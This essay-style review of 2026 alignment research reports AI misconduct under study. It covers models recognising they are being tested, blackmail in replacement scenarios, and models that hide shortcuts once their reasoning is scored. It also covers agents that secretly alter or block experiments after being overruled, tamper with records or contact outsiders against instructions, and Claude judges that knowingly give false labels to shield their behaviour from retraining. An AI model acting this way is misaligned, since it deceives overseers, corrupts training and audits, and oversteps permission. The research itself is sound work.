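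A model can also score well because it recognises the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that represent being tested, its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas may have taught the model to recognise such dilemmas, much as Hubinger and colleagues' models learned to recognise their triggers. But Sonnet 4.5 might have recognised the scenario anyway, and there was no copy without that training to compare it with.

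Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific trick that gets a model to answer harmful requests. The test cases then cover more or less the whole problem, so training that removes those failures also fixes the underlying fault. But it is hard to know whether a problem is narrow. The evidence that blackmail was not a narrow problem came from tests that looked nothing like the blackmail scenario.

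### The same cheeses, two sets of values

Correct actions may teach too little because they fit more than one principle. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with examples in which an assistant stated a preference about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might make these choices because they value affordability, prefer American products, or just like those cheeses.

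Li and colleagues wrote two specifications, one explaining the choices by affordability and the other by a preference for America. They took two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet been trained as assistants, and trained one on many synthetic documents discussing the first specification and the other on many discussing the second. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between the original training on general text and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese examples.

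After training, the first copy preferred affordable art, clothes and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These values showed most strongly in versions trained on both the documents and the cheese examples, and less strongly in versions trained on the documents without the examples.

The cheese examples are ambiguous in the same way as the blade wounds in Barnes's example. Midtraining is meant to settle the ambiguity by stating the intended reading.

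To test this on misconduct, Li and colleagues wrote a specification about an AI's attitude to being replaced. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means, and what Buddhist ideas about impermanence might offer. After midtraining, they fine-tuned the models on short conversations and tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced. The comparison models trained on conversations alone, with written reasoning included. The figures are misconduct rates:

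| Model | Before | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The comparison method also gave reasons, because its examples showed the assistant thinking before it answered. The result therefore supports explaining the principles separately and at length, not the broader claim that training on reasons works better than training on actions alone. The specification also directly addressed the temptation in the test. The model had to apply an explanation from documents and short conversations to a long task with tools, but not to a kind of misconduct the documents didn't discuss.

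Midtraining helped most when fine-tuning data was scarce. Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents the same. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. By then both versions had almost no misconduct, so the test could no longer detect a difference. The comparison also used only one training run per setting. On this evidence, midtraining reduces the number of examples a developer needs, here by a factor of about 10. We would need a harder test to learn whether it also leads to a better final model.

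### Contrary examples and undemonstrated rules

In the cheese experiment, the examples did not contradict the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a few examples do. In the paper's invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which rules out unqualified crews and gives priority among the rest to those with the fewest voyages that year.

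The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. In tests where the two crews differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the assignments (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the one the charter required, the rate fell to 13%.

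A preference for low prices does not fully explain this result. Another copy of the model was given documents about profit-seeking clerks and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. After fine-tuning with 2% of examples favouring the charter, it did so 46% of the time.

These results make sense if the model uses the documents mainly to interpret ambiguous examples. A contrary example is not ambiguous, so it is direct evidence of which motive the training rewards. Developers of large models train on data from many sources, so they would find it hard to exclude every example that conflicts with their principles.

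Baines and colleagues also ran a leave-out test. The documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% after training on unrelated ones. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the rates were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the charter documents.

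The gain on the two clauses shrank further when the researchers removed worked examples of them from the documents and left only descriptions. In a second setting, they taught models an invented version of Python. Fine-tuning on four of its rules made the models less likely to follow four others that appeared only in the documents.

Most of these experiments used one training run per condition, and both settings are far simpler than the moral problems a real agent might face. Anthropic may also have better methods than the public ones that Baines and colleagues followed. But these results are a reason to doubt that a description of a rule can reliably replace examples of it.

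*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports an earlier negative result from a model similar to o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of the model on about 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behaved well and another on documents about systems that behaved badly. The documents also gave the reasons for the systems' choices. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but mostly did not on more realistic tests of conversations and agents.

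That experiment left out the fine-tuning on correct behaviour that Li and colleagues found necessary, and its documents described particular scenarios instead of one set of principles. Its result is therefore compatible with the gains on the Qwen models, but it counts against the idea that training on documents about well-behaved AI is enough.

### Better reasons, better responses or more variety

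Kutasov and colleagues' richer training data may have succeeded because of the reasons in the responses, the responses' general quality, or the variety of situations.

The comparison between 15% and about 3% supports the first. The scenarios were of the same type, all the responses avoided misconduct, and a partial repetition with exactly 8,000 examples in each set gave similar results. But besides changing the reasoning, the added instructions encouraged openness, respect for rules and deference to people, so the responses may have shown a better course of action as well as a better argument for it. For example, an assistant might report an unfair measure to its managers instead of just continuing with its work.

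The 19% result suggests that quality mattered. Advice that had not gone through the final rewrite barely helped, even though it was written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so the instruction alone was not enough. But quality is hard to separate from reasons here, because the rewrite was meant to bring each answer closer to the constitution, which explains the values behind the behaviour it prescribes.

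Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of explanations. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many more detailed rules and was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better than detailed rules at preventing one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, this fault appeared 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations. The explanations therefore had some value beyond the added text.

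The evidence that more varied training data helps is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary harmful requests and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the task didn't need, leaving the users' messages unchanged. Reinforcement learning on the mixture improved behaviour in the agent scenarios slightly but significantly faster than training on the plain conversations. The training included no agent tasks, so the model may have learned that the presence of tools does not change which requests it should refuse.

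*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, separates this kind of variety from variety in the decisions. It compares the problem to recognising forks. New lighting and backgrounds teach a model what to ignore, while forks with two or six prongs teach it where the category ends. The tool descriptions are like new lighting. The advice data also added new kinds of decision, which may be partly why it did better than a much larger set of similar temptations.

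An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the scenarios, actions and response lengths fixed and changing only the reasons. One version would give the constitution's reasons, another would merely cite a rule, and a third would give irrelevant reasons in equally good prose. If all three worked equally well, the reasons would not explain the effect. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

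### Training on a model's written reasoning

Training on stated reasons is also risky, because a model can learn to write acceptable reasoning without acting on it. In October 2026 Google published an analysis of shortcuts, such as passing a programming test without solving the problem, in a training run that also scored the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.

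A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61% figure is. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 unmentioned, a 26% rise would mean 126 at the end, with about 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80, yet a search of the reasoning for suspicious terms would have suggested a great improvement.

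In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer scored, the model discussed shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is fairly good evidence, though from only two runs, that scoring the reasoning caused the model to stop discussing them, which was apparently easier to learn than to stop using them.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, by contrast, the model learned from examples of good reasoning, with the reasoning in the answer itself. The tests measured what the model did, so the fall from 22% to 3% was a change in actions. But the same gap between words and actions can appear after training on examples. Baines and colleagues' two charter models, one of which had seen the 2% of contrary examples, knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often in conversation, so asking them about their principles would not have told them apart. Yet one followed the charter 90% of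 the time and the other 13%.

### New failures in the summer of 2026

Anthropic applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original misconduct tests. Lynch and colleagues then looked for new kinds of failure in 14 models from six developers, including several of these Claude models. In most scenarios, another AI system played the people around the agent.

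Some results suggest that the improvement extended beyond the original tests. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the five Claude models tested did so secretly. They blocked or altered the work without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, depending on the model, but they told the team.

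In another scenario, a company founder asks an agent to help him hide a $35,000 payment to himself. Opus 4.8 tampered with the records in 1 of 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in none, GPT-5.5 in 13 and DeepSeek V4 in all 20. In some runs GPT-5.5 failed in the opposite direction: it recognised the fraud and warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. The correct response, refusing to help any further, lies between these two failures, so training against only one could push a model towards the other.

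The Claude models did worst on a task that appealed to their values. Lynch and colleagues showed them transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, either to help cause distress in AI systems or to help with mass surveillance. They had to label whether it had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "not compliant", but the prompt said that training would use transcripts with this label to discourage such behaviour. These are the percentages of wrong labels for two models:

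| Condition | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training will discourage refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Training will discourage obedience instead | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Discourages refusals, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Discourages refusals, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The first two rows had the same transcripts and the same correct answer, so most of the errors came from the stated use of the labels and not from misunderstanding the question. In their written reasoning, some judges acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to protect behaviour they considered right. Sonnet 4.6 called one such task "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself". Under the stricter definition, Mythos Preview mostly declined to give a valid label, which the constitution allows.

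These judges could give moral reasons for what they did, as *Teaching Claude Why* had encouraged, but used them to justify deceiving the people in charge. The original tests had mostly tempted agents to do wrong to survive or to achieve their assigned goals. A model could pass them and still misjudge what it is allowed to do when misconduct serves a cause it treats as good. In another scenario, Opus 4.5 believed that its company was publishing a false safety result. After managers dismissed its concerns and the system blocked its email to outside auditors, it helped a hesitant employee word a message to researchers at other companies.

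The study can't show that training on reasons caused these failures or failed to prevent them, because that would require comparing copies of the same model with and without the training. Lynch and colleagues also searched for failures, and often adjusted a scenario to particular models. They chose the labelling transcripts to cover subjects that Claude models tend to treat as important. Other developers' models had much lower error rates, between about 1% and 14%, but this may only be because nobody looked for subjects that would lead those models to make similar errors.

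The false labels also give reason to doubt automated audits, including those that developers use to check whether training has generalised. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to carry out a whole audit and label the result. When a "not compliant" label would lead to training against refusals, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 in seven. When the consequence was reversed, neither gave a wrong label.
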